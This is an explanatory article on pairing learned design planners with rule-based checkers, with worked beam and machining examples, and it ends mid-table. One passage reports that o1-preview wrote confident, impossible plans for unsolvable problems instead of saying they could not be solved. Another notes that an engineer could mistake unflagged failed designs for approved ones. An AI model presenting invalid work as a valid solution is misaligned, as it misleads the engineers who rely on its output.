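# Checking AI-generated engineering designs with symbolic verifiers, and the errors that still pass

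## Learned planners, engineering standards and checkers

A learned planner is a trained model that proposes an engineering design as a series of steps. Most are language models, which write text or program code. Others are reinforcement-learning policies, which learn by trial and reward which step to take next. A checker, also called a verifier, is software that tests the proposed design against written rules and accepts or rejects it. It is deterministic, so the same design always gets the same verdict.

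People pair learned models with rule-based checkers because their weaknesses differ. *Integrating Neurosymbolic Systems in Advanced Product Design* (Ghodsi, Rabby and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies that combine learned models with explicit rules. It describes computer-aided design (CAD) models from generative systems as "plausible rather than guaranteed feasible", so rule-based checkers or human experts have to filter them. Rule-based software enforces hard limits reliably, but somebody has to write and maintain every rule, and the software doesn't learn from earlier designs.

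### What a learned planner produces

An engineer working in CAD software rarely draws a finished solid. They sketch a flat outline, pull it into a solid (an "extrusion"), cut holes and round off edges. A learned planner outputs the same sort of recipe, a design action sequence. For a small mounting plate it might run:

1. Sketch a rectangle of 80 mm by 40 mm on the base plane.
2. Extrude it upward by 10 mm.
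3. Sketch a circle 8 mm in diameter on the top face, its centre 15 mm from a short edge.
4. Cut the circle through the full thickness.
5. Round the four upright corner edges to a radius of 2 mm.

The order of the steps matters because step 5 refers to edges that step 2 creates. *DeciCAD* (2026), a study of agents that operate CAD software, treats modelling as a sequence of actions in which each action changes a persistent document and the feedback from that change informs the next decision. A step can also be wrong without causing a software error. If step 3 uses 3 mm instead of 15 mm, the hole breaks out through the side of the plate, but the program still runs and produces a valid solid.

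*CAD-WAM* (2026) traces the use of these sequences to DeepCAD, a 2021 model that came with a dataset of 178,238 sketch-and-extrude sequences. In the format *RealCAD* (2026) describes, each command is a row of 17 numbers. One gives the command's type (line, arc, circle or extrusion), and the other 16 give positions, angles, distances and the way the new solid joins the old one. This format has no good way to select an existing edge, which step 5 requires, so *Pointer-CAD* (2026) adds pointers to edges and faces. Many language models now write ordinary code for a CAD library such as CadQuery instead of using a special format.

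Outside CAD, structural planners choose beam sections, manufacturing planners decide the order of a machine's cuts, and assembly planners place parts or bricks.

### How far the models had come by late 2026

The proposals improved quickly during 2026. *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (Gallagher, 2026), an architect's account, describes a test of 13 models. Each model got rough sketches of a simple house and a finished drawing set for a different house, and had to produce full construction drawings. Models from 2025 and early 2026 mostly produced cartoonish drawings. No model released before September drew the floor plans without significant layout errors. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, produced a set that Gallagher judged good enough for a building permit.

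It reached that result with the help of written comments and two rounds of marked-up corrections. Gallagher gave the most feedback to the model with the best first draft, so the test is a poor way to rank models. But it gives a fair picture of how an office treats a junior's drawings, which is probably more useful to know.

Benchmarks from the same months support the same conclusion. Stevenson (2026) reports in *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 on a test that includes rebuilding parts and assemblies from drawings, while Fable 5.1 scored 0.444 in the same configuration. In *CADAgentBench*, Wu (2026) tested 11 agents on mechanical design work, from reconstructing parts to structural optimisation, and the best scored 75.0%. In *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, from November 2026, OpenAI says its models already help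 its own teams test ideas for physical products.

Whole professional jobs are harder. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) assembled 85 tasks of the kind an engineering firm would bill for, each with about 61 project files to search through. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5.5 running in the Claude Code agent software, scored 50.6% overall and 46.6% on the ten structural tasks. On the tasks that engineers and AI agents built together, its deliverables met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the deliverables met every hard constraint (those concerning safety or feasibility).

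For engineering, 41.3% is the relevant figure, because nobody can sign off a beam that is only 91% compliant. The agents got no feedback from the grader while they worked, so the gap between the two figures roughly indicates how much a planner leaves for a checker to find.

### What an engineering standard contains

A standard is a published set of design rules that laws and contracts often make binding. One example is CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), the European Committee for Standardization's draft revision of the volume on which Europe's other structural standards are based. It divides what can go wrong into two kinds of limit state. Ultimate limit states concern safety problems such as rupture, buckling, loss of balance and fatigue. Serviceability limit states concern whether people can use the building in comfort and whether it visibly sags or cracks.

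To check strength, the designer first works out the loads. For wind or snow, the starting value has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year, or once in 50 years on average. The designer then multiplies each load by a partial safety factor, which is 1.35 for permanent loads such as the building's own weight and 1.5 for variable ones such as people and furniture. A further factor, from 0.9 to 1.1, depends on how bad a collapse would be. Because variable loads seldom peak together, the standard also prescribes load combinations, in which the designer reduces the accompanying variable loads (to 0.7 of their value for office floors and 0.6 for wind).

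Deflection limits depend on what the sagging would harm. CEN suggests span/250 for appearance, span/300 for the comfort of users, span/500 where brittle partition walls stand on the floor, and span/1000 for a frame around windows with no play between glass and frame. Each limit applies to a particular load combination. Any country may substitute its own values, and the parties to a project may agree on others.

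Standards also prescribe details directly, such as the minimum distance from a bolt hole to the edge of a plate. These clauses are the easiest to check automatically, since a program only has to measure the design.

Other clauses call for judgement. The designer must consider "all conditions that can reasonably be foreseen", and an accident must not cause damage out of proportion to its cause. A program cannot evaluate "reasonably" until somebody decides what it means for the particular building. The draft also states that it makes no allowance for gross human errors. UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*, the Italian standards body's summary of a later draft, lists what the rules assume: qualified and experienced designers, adequate supervision, proper materials, maintenance, and use as the design intended. The numerical limits were therefore not meant to make a design safe regardless of who or what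 produced it.

### A worked example

For example, a steel floor beam spans 6 m between simple supports and carries a uniform load of 15 kN/m. The steel is grade S235, which yields at 235 MPa. For simplicity, the strength and deflection checks use the same load. The deflection limit is span/250, or 24 mm.

Suppose the planner proposes an IPE 240, a standard I-shaped section 240 mm deep. The greatest bending moment is

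M = wL²/8 = 15 × 6² / 8 = 67.5 kNm.

Dividing by the section modulus W, a measure of the shape's resistance to bending (324 cm³ here), gives a stress of about 208 MPa. That is under the limit. The deflection at midspan is

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI),

where E is the stiffness of steel (210,000 MPa) and I the second moment of area of the section (3,892 cm⁴). It comes to about 31 mm, which is too much. The next size up, an IPE 270 with W = 429 cm³ and I = 5,790 cm⁴, passes both checks. Engineers express such results as utilisation, the demand divided by what the rule permits, so that any value above 1 fails.

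| Section | Stress (limit 235 MPa) | Utilisation | Deflection (limit 24 mm) | Utilisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPE 240 | 208 MPa | 0.89 | 31 mm | 1.29 | Fails |
| IPE 270 | 157 MPa | 0.67 | 21 mm | 0.87 | Passes |

A checker can do this arithmetic in an instant and report the deflection of the IPE 240 back to the planner, which then tries a larger section. That cycle of report and revision is a repair loop. (Neither calculation tests whether the beam would buckle sideways.)

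The IPE 270 passed, but it could fail with more information about the building. If 5 of the 15 kN/m are permanent load and 10 are variable, applying the safety factors to the strength check raises the design load to 21.75 kN/m and the stress to 228 MPa, which only just passes. In a building of the higher consequence class, the factor of 1.1 raises the stress to 251 MPa and the beam fails. The beam can also fail on deflection, even if the strength check is left unchanged. If the floor carries brittle partitions, the deflection limit is span/500, or 12 mm, and the variable load alone causes about 14 mm. The formulas are the same in every case, but the result depends on information about the building that somebody has to supply.

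### Sound, complete and false accept

The specification is the set of written requirements in a form the checker can run. A checker is sound if it never accepts a design that violates its specification, and complete if it never rejects a design that meets it. A checker can be both sound and complete even if its specification is flawed.

A false accept is a design that passes the checker but does not meet the real requirement. If a checker's only specification is "bending stress at most 235 MPa", it can be sound and complete and still accept the IPE 240 for a floor that must not sag. The missing deflection test is a coverage gap. A false accept can therefore come from a fault in the checker or from a wrong specification, and a proof of soundness helps only with the first.

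*OceanCoder* (2026) studies a language model that writes simulation programs for ocean engineering. It compares automatic checks with manual inspection of 100 generated programs. The simplest check tested whether a program ran to the end. Seventy did, but 22 of those failed the engineering task. The check rejected no valid program, so all of its errors on this sample were false accepts.

Sixteen of the 22 had wrong model inputs, such as a line diameter of 55 mm where the task prescribed 70 mm, and a check on inputs caught all sixteen. The other six extracted the wrong result from the simulation, and a check on outputs caught them. These results are encouraging, but the input check relied on prescribed values. If the planner chooses the diameter itself, a checker needs another basis for judging it wrong.

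Coverage gaps also occur with strong models. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra build CAD models from 12 text descriptions. All 12 met every listed requirement, but the list did not cover gaps between parts or missing mechanical connections.

### From intent to built object

Engineers put their intent into a written requirement, which is then translated into an executable rule. A solver checks a model of the design against that rule and returns a verdict, and the object is built afterwards. An error can enter at any of these steps, and the later steps usually pass it on.

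Suppose a client wants a floor whose tiles will not crack, but the brief records only "office floor, 6 m span". The brief omits the tiles, which call for a deflection limit of span/500 if they are rigidly fixed. The requirement can change again when someone turns it into code. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework…*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a structural design framework whose checker applies span/250 to simply supported beams, span/200 to cantilevers and span/300 to continuous beams. CEN instead chooses the limit by what the deflection would damage. Both sets of rules include span/250, but they apply it differently, so a beam can satisfy one set and break the other.

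The model of the design is a simplified description for calculation, including its loads, supports and materials. A language model that builds this description can misread a parameter, as happened with the 55 mm line. The solver then computes stresses and deflections. For anything more complicated than a single beam, it usually uses finite element analysis, which divides the structure into small pieces and calculates how they deform together. The same structural framework tests its software on ten standard cases and requires an error below 1% where an exact answer exists. These tests guard against a faulty solver but don't detect a wrong load, which makes the results useless however precisely the solver calculates them.

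The step that extracts a verdict from the results can also fail, as it did in six of the ocean-engineering programs. Finally, the built object may differ from the design that was checked. CEN notes that its calculated deflections leave out construction tolerances, and every limit is based on the assumption that the builder used the steel specified on the drawing.

The structural framework's account of error covers the solver, the construction of the model and compliance with the design code. The software does not cover what the client wanted or what the contractor built, so these have to be checked by other means.

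### Four views on combining planner and checker

Hardly anyone in this field proposes building from unchecked output, but people disagree about where the check belongs and who should make the final decision.

One view is that the planner should be free to propose any plan, and separate, independent software should decide whether to accept it or return the violations. The structural framework works this way, as do plan validators, which execute, step by step, plans written in a formal language.

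Others think the planner should be unable to propose a forbidden step, so they restrict its actions. *DeciCAD* partly does this with a vocabulary of meaningful CAD actions that run on a live document.

Another approach uses the checks to train the planner, so that it tends to produce good designs. *PhyCAD* (2026) gives each program its model generates a grade of 0 if it fails to build a solid, 1 if it fails the geometric requirements, 2 if it fails the physical limits, and 3 if it passes every check. It then trains the model on these grades by reinforcement learning.

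*Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) takes the view that a responsible engineer must decide, using the results of software checks as evidence. It expects agents to propose changes, tools to check them, and engineers to review and authorise them before release. It also allows for AI reviewers but does not count their reviews as verification, because a reviewer built on the same model as the designer is not truly independent of it.

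## The view that an independent checker should decide: plans in formal languages

Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. A program looking for a sequence of forty machining steps may have to search an enormous number of combinations, but a program checking a sequence only has to go through the forty steps once. People who want an independent checker to decide rely on this difference, since a language model can quickly guess at plans on almost any subject.

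Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) developed this view into a framework called LLM-Modulo in *Position*. They regard language models as "giant external non-veridical memories", meaning huge stores of knowledge that nobody should trust without checking. A language model can therefore supply ideas, but something else has to judge them.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan. A bank of checkers, called critics, then tests it. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether each step is possible when its turn comes and whether the plan stays within the available resources. Soft critics, which may themselves be language models, judge things like style or fit with the user's preferences. The model also converts the plan into the different formats the critics need.

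A controller collects the problems the checkers find and turns them into a feedback prompt for the next attempt. The feedback can be "try again", a single error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair. The controller can also word the prompt so that the model tries a different kind of plan.

A plan leaves the loop only when every hard critic accepts it. If the hard critics are sound, every such plan meets the specification, however bad the model is. The guarantee would hold even if a random text generator replaced the model, but the loop would take impractically long to produce a plan. The model's quality determines whether the loop produces a plan and how soon.

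The authors keep people out of the loop itself. Experts help write the critics' rules once per domain, and users help complete the problem statement once per problem. Checking every attempt by hand would take too long, and someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing, like the questioners of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

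### Why the authors distrust self-checking

Kambhampati and colleagues reject one argument for the simpler option of having a model check its own plans, which is that checking may be easier than planning, so a model that plans badly might still check well. They think language models mostly retrieve approximate matches from their training data, and that the difficulty of the underlying problem makes no difference to a system that retrieves.

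The evidence comes from graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. GPT-4 was no better at verifying colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers in a loop, it did worse than with a single attempt, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

In *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier*, Shao, You and colleagues found a similar weakness when models played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 solved over 80% of the puzzles when they rated their own partial solutions. With a target of 28 or 30, their success rate fell to around 60%, and two weaker models solved none. The researchers suspect that the internet is full of worked examples for 24. The models may also have proposed worse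 moves, so the drop doesn't prove that self-evaluation alone caused it.

### Tests with o1

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested whether it still needed a checker. The o1-preview version solved 97.8% of 600 small problems in Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, but only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

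The authors then put o1-preview in a loop with a sound checker and allowed up to ten rounds.

| Task | Solved alone | Solved with checker | Cost alone | Cost with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

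The gains are large but vary widely. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid, and a wrong push may be impossible to undo. Drilling a hole in a part can't be undone either, so in machining it matters that the checker tests the plan before the machine runs it.

The authors also made 100 Blocksworld problems unsolvable. The model identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full, impossible plan for 54. A checker would reject all 54, but it tests only the plan it is given, so it cannot show that no valid plan exists. The loop would run until it reached its limit.

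In the same tests, Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in the standard Blocksworld and Logistics sets in about an eighth of a second each. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that such planners are far more efficient where they apply, but argue that they apply to few real problems, because somebody has to express the whole problem in a language the planner can search. Critics are easier to combine, since an engineer can run one program to check cost, another to check tool access and a third to check strength on the same proposal, without building a planner that handles all three. I expect this to be the most persuasive argument for the framework in engineering design.

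These results are out of date. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that GPT-5, without a checker's help, performs about as well as the best conventional planners. But the case for an external checker never depended on planners being weak, even if its supporters often argued as though it did. Even when a model is right 98% of the time, it gives the user no way to tell which plans are wrong.

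### A machining domain in PDDL

A checker needs the plan's actions in a form it can execute. This is usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects (what it changes). A problem combines a domain, which lists the actions, with an initial state and a goal.

Suppose a workshop has to put a bolt through a plate. A machinist clamps the plate, drills a hole, reams it and inserts the bolt. Reaming means enlarging a drilled hole very slightly with a second tool, to give it an accurate diameter and a smooth wall. The domain has four actions:

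| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | Plate loose | Plate clamped | Plate loose |
| Drill | Plate clamped, hole undrilled | Hole drilled | Hole undrilled |
| Ream | Plate clamped, hole drilled | Hole reamed | (nothing) |
| Insert bolt | Hole reamed, bolt free | Bolt in hole | Bolt free |

In PDDL itself, the reaming action looks like this:

```
(:action ream
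  :parameters (?h - hole)
  :precondition (and (plate-clamped) (drilled ?h))
  :effect (reamed ?h))
```

At the start, the plate is loose, the hole is undrilled and the bolt is free. The goal is "bolt in hole". The validator treats anything absent from its list of facts as false.

Now suppose a language model proposes the order clamp, ream, drill, insert bolt. A plan validator such as VAL, which Kambhampati and colleagues use as a hard critic, executes the plan on its list of facts:

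1. **Clamp.** The plate is loose, so the action can go ahead. The validator deletes "plate loose" and adds "plate clamped".
2. **Ream.** The plate is clamped, but "hole drilled" is not on the list. The validator rejects the plan here and reports the missing precondition.

The validator only compares the entries in the table with a list of facts, so it needs no information about metal, and the same program would work for blocks or aircraft. The model receives the report and only has to swap two steps. On the second run, all four actions are possible and the final list contains "bolt in hole", so the validator accepts the plan. If the model had left out the last step, every action would still have been possible, but the validator would have rejected the plan because it didn't meet the goal.

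Kambhampati and colleagues report that this kind of feedback from VAL raised a language model's success in Blocksworld to 82% within 15 rounds. In a version with misleading names for the actions and objects, success reached only about 10%. The rules were the same, so VAL could check the plans equally well, but the model could no longer make plausible guesses.

### Numbers and durations

An engineer can't express much with only true-or-false facts. *PDDL2.1* (2011) extends the language with numeric quantities and actions that take time. *Efficient Temporal Piecewise-Linear Numeric Planning with Lazy Consistency Checking* (2021) describes a numeric condition as a comparison between an arithmetic expression and a constant.

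The workshop can now record diameters. Drilling sets the hole's diameter to that of the drill, and reaming sets it to that of the reamer. Suppose the reamer is 8.0 mm wide and should remove between 0.1 and 0.3 mm. The reaming action then gets two more preconditions:

reamer diameter − hole diameter ≥ 0.1 mm

reamer diameter − hole diameter ≤ 0.3 mm

A plan that drills at 7.0 mm fails because the reamer would have to remove 1.0 mm, but a plan that drills at 7.8 mm passes. The same kind of condition can limit total machining time or the number of holes a drill makes before replacement.

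In PDDL2.1, actions with a duration have conditions for their start, their end and the whole time in between. If drilling lasts 40 seconds, for example, the plate has to stay clamped throughout. A plan that starts drilling at 10 seconds and releases the plate at 45 is invalid, because drilling continues until 50. A check of the starting conditions alone would miss this error, since the plate is clamped when drilling starts. PDDL2.1 defines the validity of a timed plan by converting it into a plan of instantaneous actions, so a validator can still check it event by event.

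Some questions are still awkward to write as a list of inequalities. Whether the drill's chuck would hit the clamp, for example, depends on the shapes of two solid objects, so a geometry program is better suited to checking it.

### A faulty plan that passes

Suppose that, in the earlier simple domain without numbers, the drawing calls for an 8 mm hole, but the model chooses a 10 mm drill and a matching reamer. The validator accepts its plan to clamp, drill, ream and insert the bolt, but in the workshop the bolt has 2 mm of play.

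This is a coverage gap, like the missing deflection test for the floor beam. The domain has no term for diameter, so the validator cannot distinguish the good plan from the bad one. It reports no error for the repair loop to act on, so extra rounds or a stricter validator would not help.

Adding diameters helps only if somebody writes the right conditions. A natural condition for inserting the bolt is that the hole must be at least as wide as the bolt. The 10 mm hole satisfies this, so the domain also needs an upper limit on the gap, which is easy to forget because people usually worry that the bolt won't go in. Even then, the domain has no term for position, so a hole that breaks out through the side of the plate would still pass.

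LLM-Modulo lets the language model help to write these domains, with experts correcting its drafts. This saves labour, but the model can leave a condition out of a domain just as it can make an error in a plan, and it can also make errors when translating text into PDDL. Kambhampati and colleagues say that for real problems, such as NASA's mission planning, the critics can at best give "no objection" certificates, which is also all the validator gave the 10 mm hole.

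### Ordering rules and shared workspaces

Some requirements concern a whole sequence of events and don't belong to any one action. Engineers can write these in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Globally" means that a condition holds at every moment, "eventually" that it holds at some moment, and "until" that one condition holds up to the moment when another becomes true. The rule that drilling comes before reaming becomes

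(not ream) until drill.

This formula also requires that drilling happen at some point. A plan that neither drills nor reams would violate it, although most people would say the plan respects the order. Small differences like this are a good reason to have someone review the formulas.

*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) combines temporal logic with first-order logic, which can state facts about objects and their properties. A language model translates the user's requirements into formulas, and an expert reviews them. One program, Z3, checks the first-order rules, and another, Spot, handles the temporal ones. In the paper's navigation example, a driver must visit cities C and D before G. The model's first route skipped D. The checker returned it with the rule that the route broke, and the model produced a longer route that passed.

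On Blocksworld problems with up to 13 blocks, GPT-4o succeeded more often when the feedback in its prompt identified the failed step and the reason than when it stated only that the plan was invalid. SafePilot checks complete plans, because a system that approves one step at a time can approve steps that make the goal unreachable. The stated guarantee is only that any plan SafePilot outputs meets the formulas. If the loop reaches its limit, SafePilot reports failure.

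Plans are harder to check when several machines work at once, because their actions can overlap in many orders. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) uses a discrete event model for this. The model has states, such as a robot being idle or carrying a part, and events that change them, such as the start or completion of a task.

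In their case study, GPT-5 assigns assembly tasks to robots that share a workstation. Software converts the plan into a network of all the joint states the robots could reach, and converts each safety rule into a small state machine that enters a violation state when the rule is broken. The checker then explores the network and the state machines together. If any possible order of events leads to a violation, the checker returns that order to GPT-5. In one returned order, a robot started to move a gear before another robot had moved a pin that had to be moved first.

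The authors ran 20 trials in each of three scenarios, with at most five repairs per trial.

| Robots / parts / rules | Rules satisfied, GPT-5 alone | Rules satisfied, with checker | Average repairs | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 / 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 0.1 s |
| 3 / 4 / 3 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 2.2 | 1.5 s |
| 4 / 6 / 4 | 50% | 86.3% | 3.9 | 25.5 s |

The results stay below 100% because GPT-5 didn't always turn the feedback into a correct plan. This failure is much less worrying than a false accept, provided the factory refuses to run a plan that the checker has rejected. The checking time is harder to fix. Doubling the robots and parts raised the number of states the checker explored from 170 to 14,618, and a real factory has more than four robots. The paper proposes checking larger systems in parts.

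Lim and colleagues explicitly assume that an expert has confirmed that the formulas express the intended safety rules, that the system can observe every event that matters to safety, and that the factory can make the product. The first assumption excludes the kind of error that let the 10 mm hole pass the check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious form of the view extends it from single plans to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of safety-critical AI should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, much as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The guarantee needs three components:

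- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

In the workshop, the PDDL domain is a very small world model, the goal and rules are the specification, and VAL is the verifier.

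The authors mainly argue that testing can't rule out failures nobody has thought to test for. They compare AI with early bridge building, writing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4%. As in LLM-Modulo, the guarantee doesn't depend on understanding the AI. A proof may be very hard to find, but a few hundred lines of code can check it, so people need to trust only that code and the statement being proved.

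Each component has its own scale. The scale for verifiers runs from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Only levels 8 and above give strong guarantees. The scale for world models runs from no model at all, through black-box simulators and models that experts have audited, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. The definition also requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to safety. The four-action workshop domain fails that requirement if a loose bolt is dangerous.

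A calculation in the paper shows how much a plan's success depends on the world model, even if the proof is flawless. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

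*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's authors, names two critiques as the most substantive. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", since somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and he doubts that it will give strong guarantees against major AI threats soon.

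Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is an advantage in engineering, because a reviewer can find a missing diameter much more easily in a written domain than in a neural network. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and the proof doesn't help find missing ones.

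The proposal has been tried in Britain. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, backs a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show AI working in safety-critical physical settings under mathematical guarantees, in order to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

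That plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the strand for developing specialised AI because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities. The programme moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity first. The programme's new director, Ammann, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

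Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. An earlier American programme had already produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter. In software, what is verified is also much closer to what runs, whereas a drilled plate can differ from its model in ways nobody recorded. Ammann expects AI to make proofs far easier to produce, and concludes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools that help people write and audit specifications, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It plans to cover industrial processes and medical devices later, but is due to end in 2027.

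## The same view in physical design: strength, code limits and manufacturability

A plan validator compares each step of a plan with a list of facts. A checker for physical designs has to calculate its facts first, because a list of design actions doesn't include how far a beam will sag. It needs a model of the object and a program to solve the model, and either can be wrong. In their structural framework, whose deflection limits appeared earlier, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to guard against both kinds of error.

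### From a request to a verdict

The user describes a structure in ordinary language. Language-model agents turn the description into parameters such as spans, loads, material and section sizes, and conventional code does the calculations. The system handles five types of structure: simply supported beams, cantilevers (fixed at one end only), continuous beams (which run over several supports), trusses (triangles of straight bars) and frames (beams and columns with rigid joints).

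The system tests its solver on ten standard problems, including continuous beams, trusses and frames, which mostly have no convenient textbook formula. Luo and colleagues modelled these separately in ANSYS, a commercial finite element program, and allow a difference of 2–3%. Anyone who changes the solver has to rerun all ten problems before the system can use it. Luo and colleagues also recalculated eight of the ten with third-party code. The beam results agreed to within 0.2%, but for the two trusses they compared only the stresses.

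The system then checks that the model of the structure has joints, at least one restraint at a support, and loads in the right places. A model can pass these tests with only one restraint, although a flat structure needs at least three to stay in place. It can also pass if an agent has misread a 6 m beam as 9 m. So the system also draws the structure and waits for the user to confirm it, which is probably the best defence against a misread span. In the experiments, however, a script gave default answers in the user's place, so the results don't show how often people would notice such an error.

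After solving the model, the software compares the results with code limits on deflection, stress and the slenderness of truss bars in compression, which buckle if they are too long and thin. It lists each violation with its type, the actual value, the limit and the excess.

### The repair prompt

If θ stands for the design parameters, Ψ for the finite element calculation and Φ for the comparison with the code, the list of violations is

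V = Φ(Ψ(θ)).

If V is empty, the design passes. Otherwise the software writes the violations into a prompt P, and the language model proposes new parameters:

θₖ₊₁ = LLM(P(θₖ, Vₖ)).

The cycle repeats until V is empty or the loop reaches its limit of ten rounds.

For the IPE 240 beam in the earlier example, the prompt would give a deflection of 31 mm against a limit of 24 mm, an excess of 29%, which is much more useful than "failed". Deflection is inversely proportional to the second moment of area, so the beam needs a section whose second moment is at least 29% higher, or about 5,020 cm⁴. The next size up, the IPE 270, has 5,790 cm⁴. The paper compares this feedback to a gradient because it gives the model both a direction and a distance.

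The prompt also gives advice, which isn't always good. In the paper's example, a deflection is 21% over the limit and the prompt tells the model to "increase the section height or raise the material grade". But a stronger grade of steel is no stiffer, so raising the grade doesn't reduce a steel beam's deflection. (In concrete it helps a little.) If the model raises only the grade, the solver calculates the same deflection and the checker rejects the design again, so bad advice can waste a round but can't cause a false accept.

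Once a design passes, a second loop tries to improve it. The software scores the design for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the score is too low, the model proposes three variants, the software analyses each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring variant.

### Results on 44 cases

Luo and colleagues ran 44 cases with the language model DeepSeek V4 in four configurations: a single prompt without tools, a single agent with all the tools, a team of five agents with both loops switched off, and the same team with the loops on. Without the loops, adding tools and agents did not change the compliance rate, which was 56.8% in all three configurations, and quality scores did not differ significantly. The complete system, which sent violations back to the model, reached 98.6% compliance.

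| Structure | Cases | Compliant, five agents without loops | Compliant, complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |

Each case was run five or ten times per configuration, but without the loops the model produced essentially the same design every time. The 56.8% is 25 of the 44 cases, so the evidence for the improvement comes from the other 19, not from hundreds of independent trials. The improvement is still large, and it required two to three times as much computation.

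In a smaller test on nine cases, compliance fell from 100% to 71.1% without the repair loop, but stayed at 100% without the loop that improves scores. The paper also credits the repair loop with most of the gain in quality on the 23 cases it labels as starting with undersized sections. Those labels don't match the results. The 23 cases include eight of the twelve simply supported beams, although all twelve passed without repair, and leave out the four continuous beams that failed.

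Replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference on five cases. Sonnet 4.6 is well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably pass more often without help.

The complete system used 5.8% less material. The minimum safety factor, averaged over all designs, fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. Many of the designs the model made on its own failed despite the average of 10.4, so it probably made some far too heavy while others broke code limits. The loops corrected both faults, but trimming a heavy design also removes margin that might have covered an error elsewhere.

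### Why only frames still failed

About six of the complete system's 440 runs ended without a compliant design, all of them for frames. The loop can change the size of a frame's members but not its layout, so it can't add a column or a diagonal brace. If a frame is too flexible because of its layout, larger sections help only up to a point, and the loop may reach its limit before the design complies.

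Luo and colleagues ran each of the nine frames ten times and recorded only six failures in total, so every frame passed at least four times. Suitable sections therefore existed for every layout, and the loop sometimes failed to find them. This seems a milder problem than the one they infer, which is that the loop can do nothing about a defect in the layout.

The system marked each of the six non-compliant designs as failed, kept the violations in the report and left the decision to the engineer. If it had delivered its last attempts without flagging the failures, an engineer could have taken these designs for approved ones.

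### What the compliance rate leaves out

The 98.6% measures how often the model satisfied the same checker that drives the loop, so it can't reveal designs the checker wrongly accepted. Finding those would take an independent review, and the paper leaves a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

A reviewer would have to look for many problems that the solver misses. All the structures are planar, so the solver cannot show a beam twisting or buckling sideways. The analysis is also linear-elastic, so it assumes that deformation stays proportional to load and that the material always springs back. Real concrete cracks under ordinary loads and then sags more than an uncracked model predicts. A real building also needs many other checks, including those on its connections and foundations.

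### Rules about making the part

A part can be strong enough and still be impossible to make. The rules depend on the manufacturing process:

| Rule | Process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
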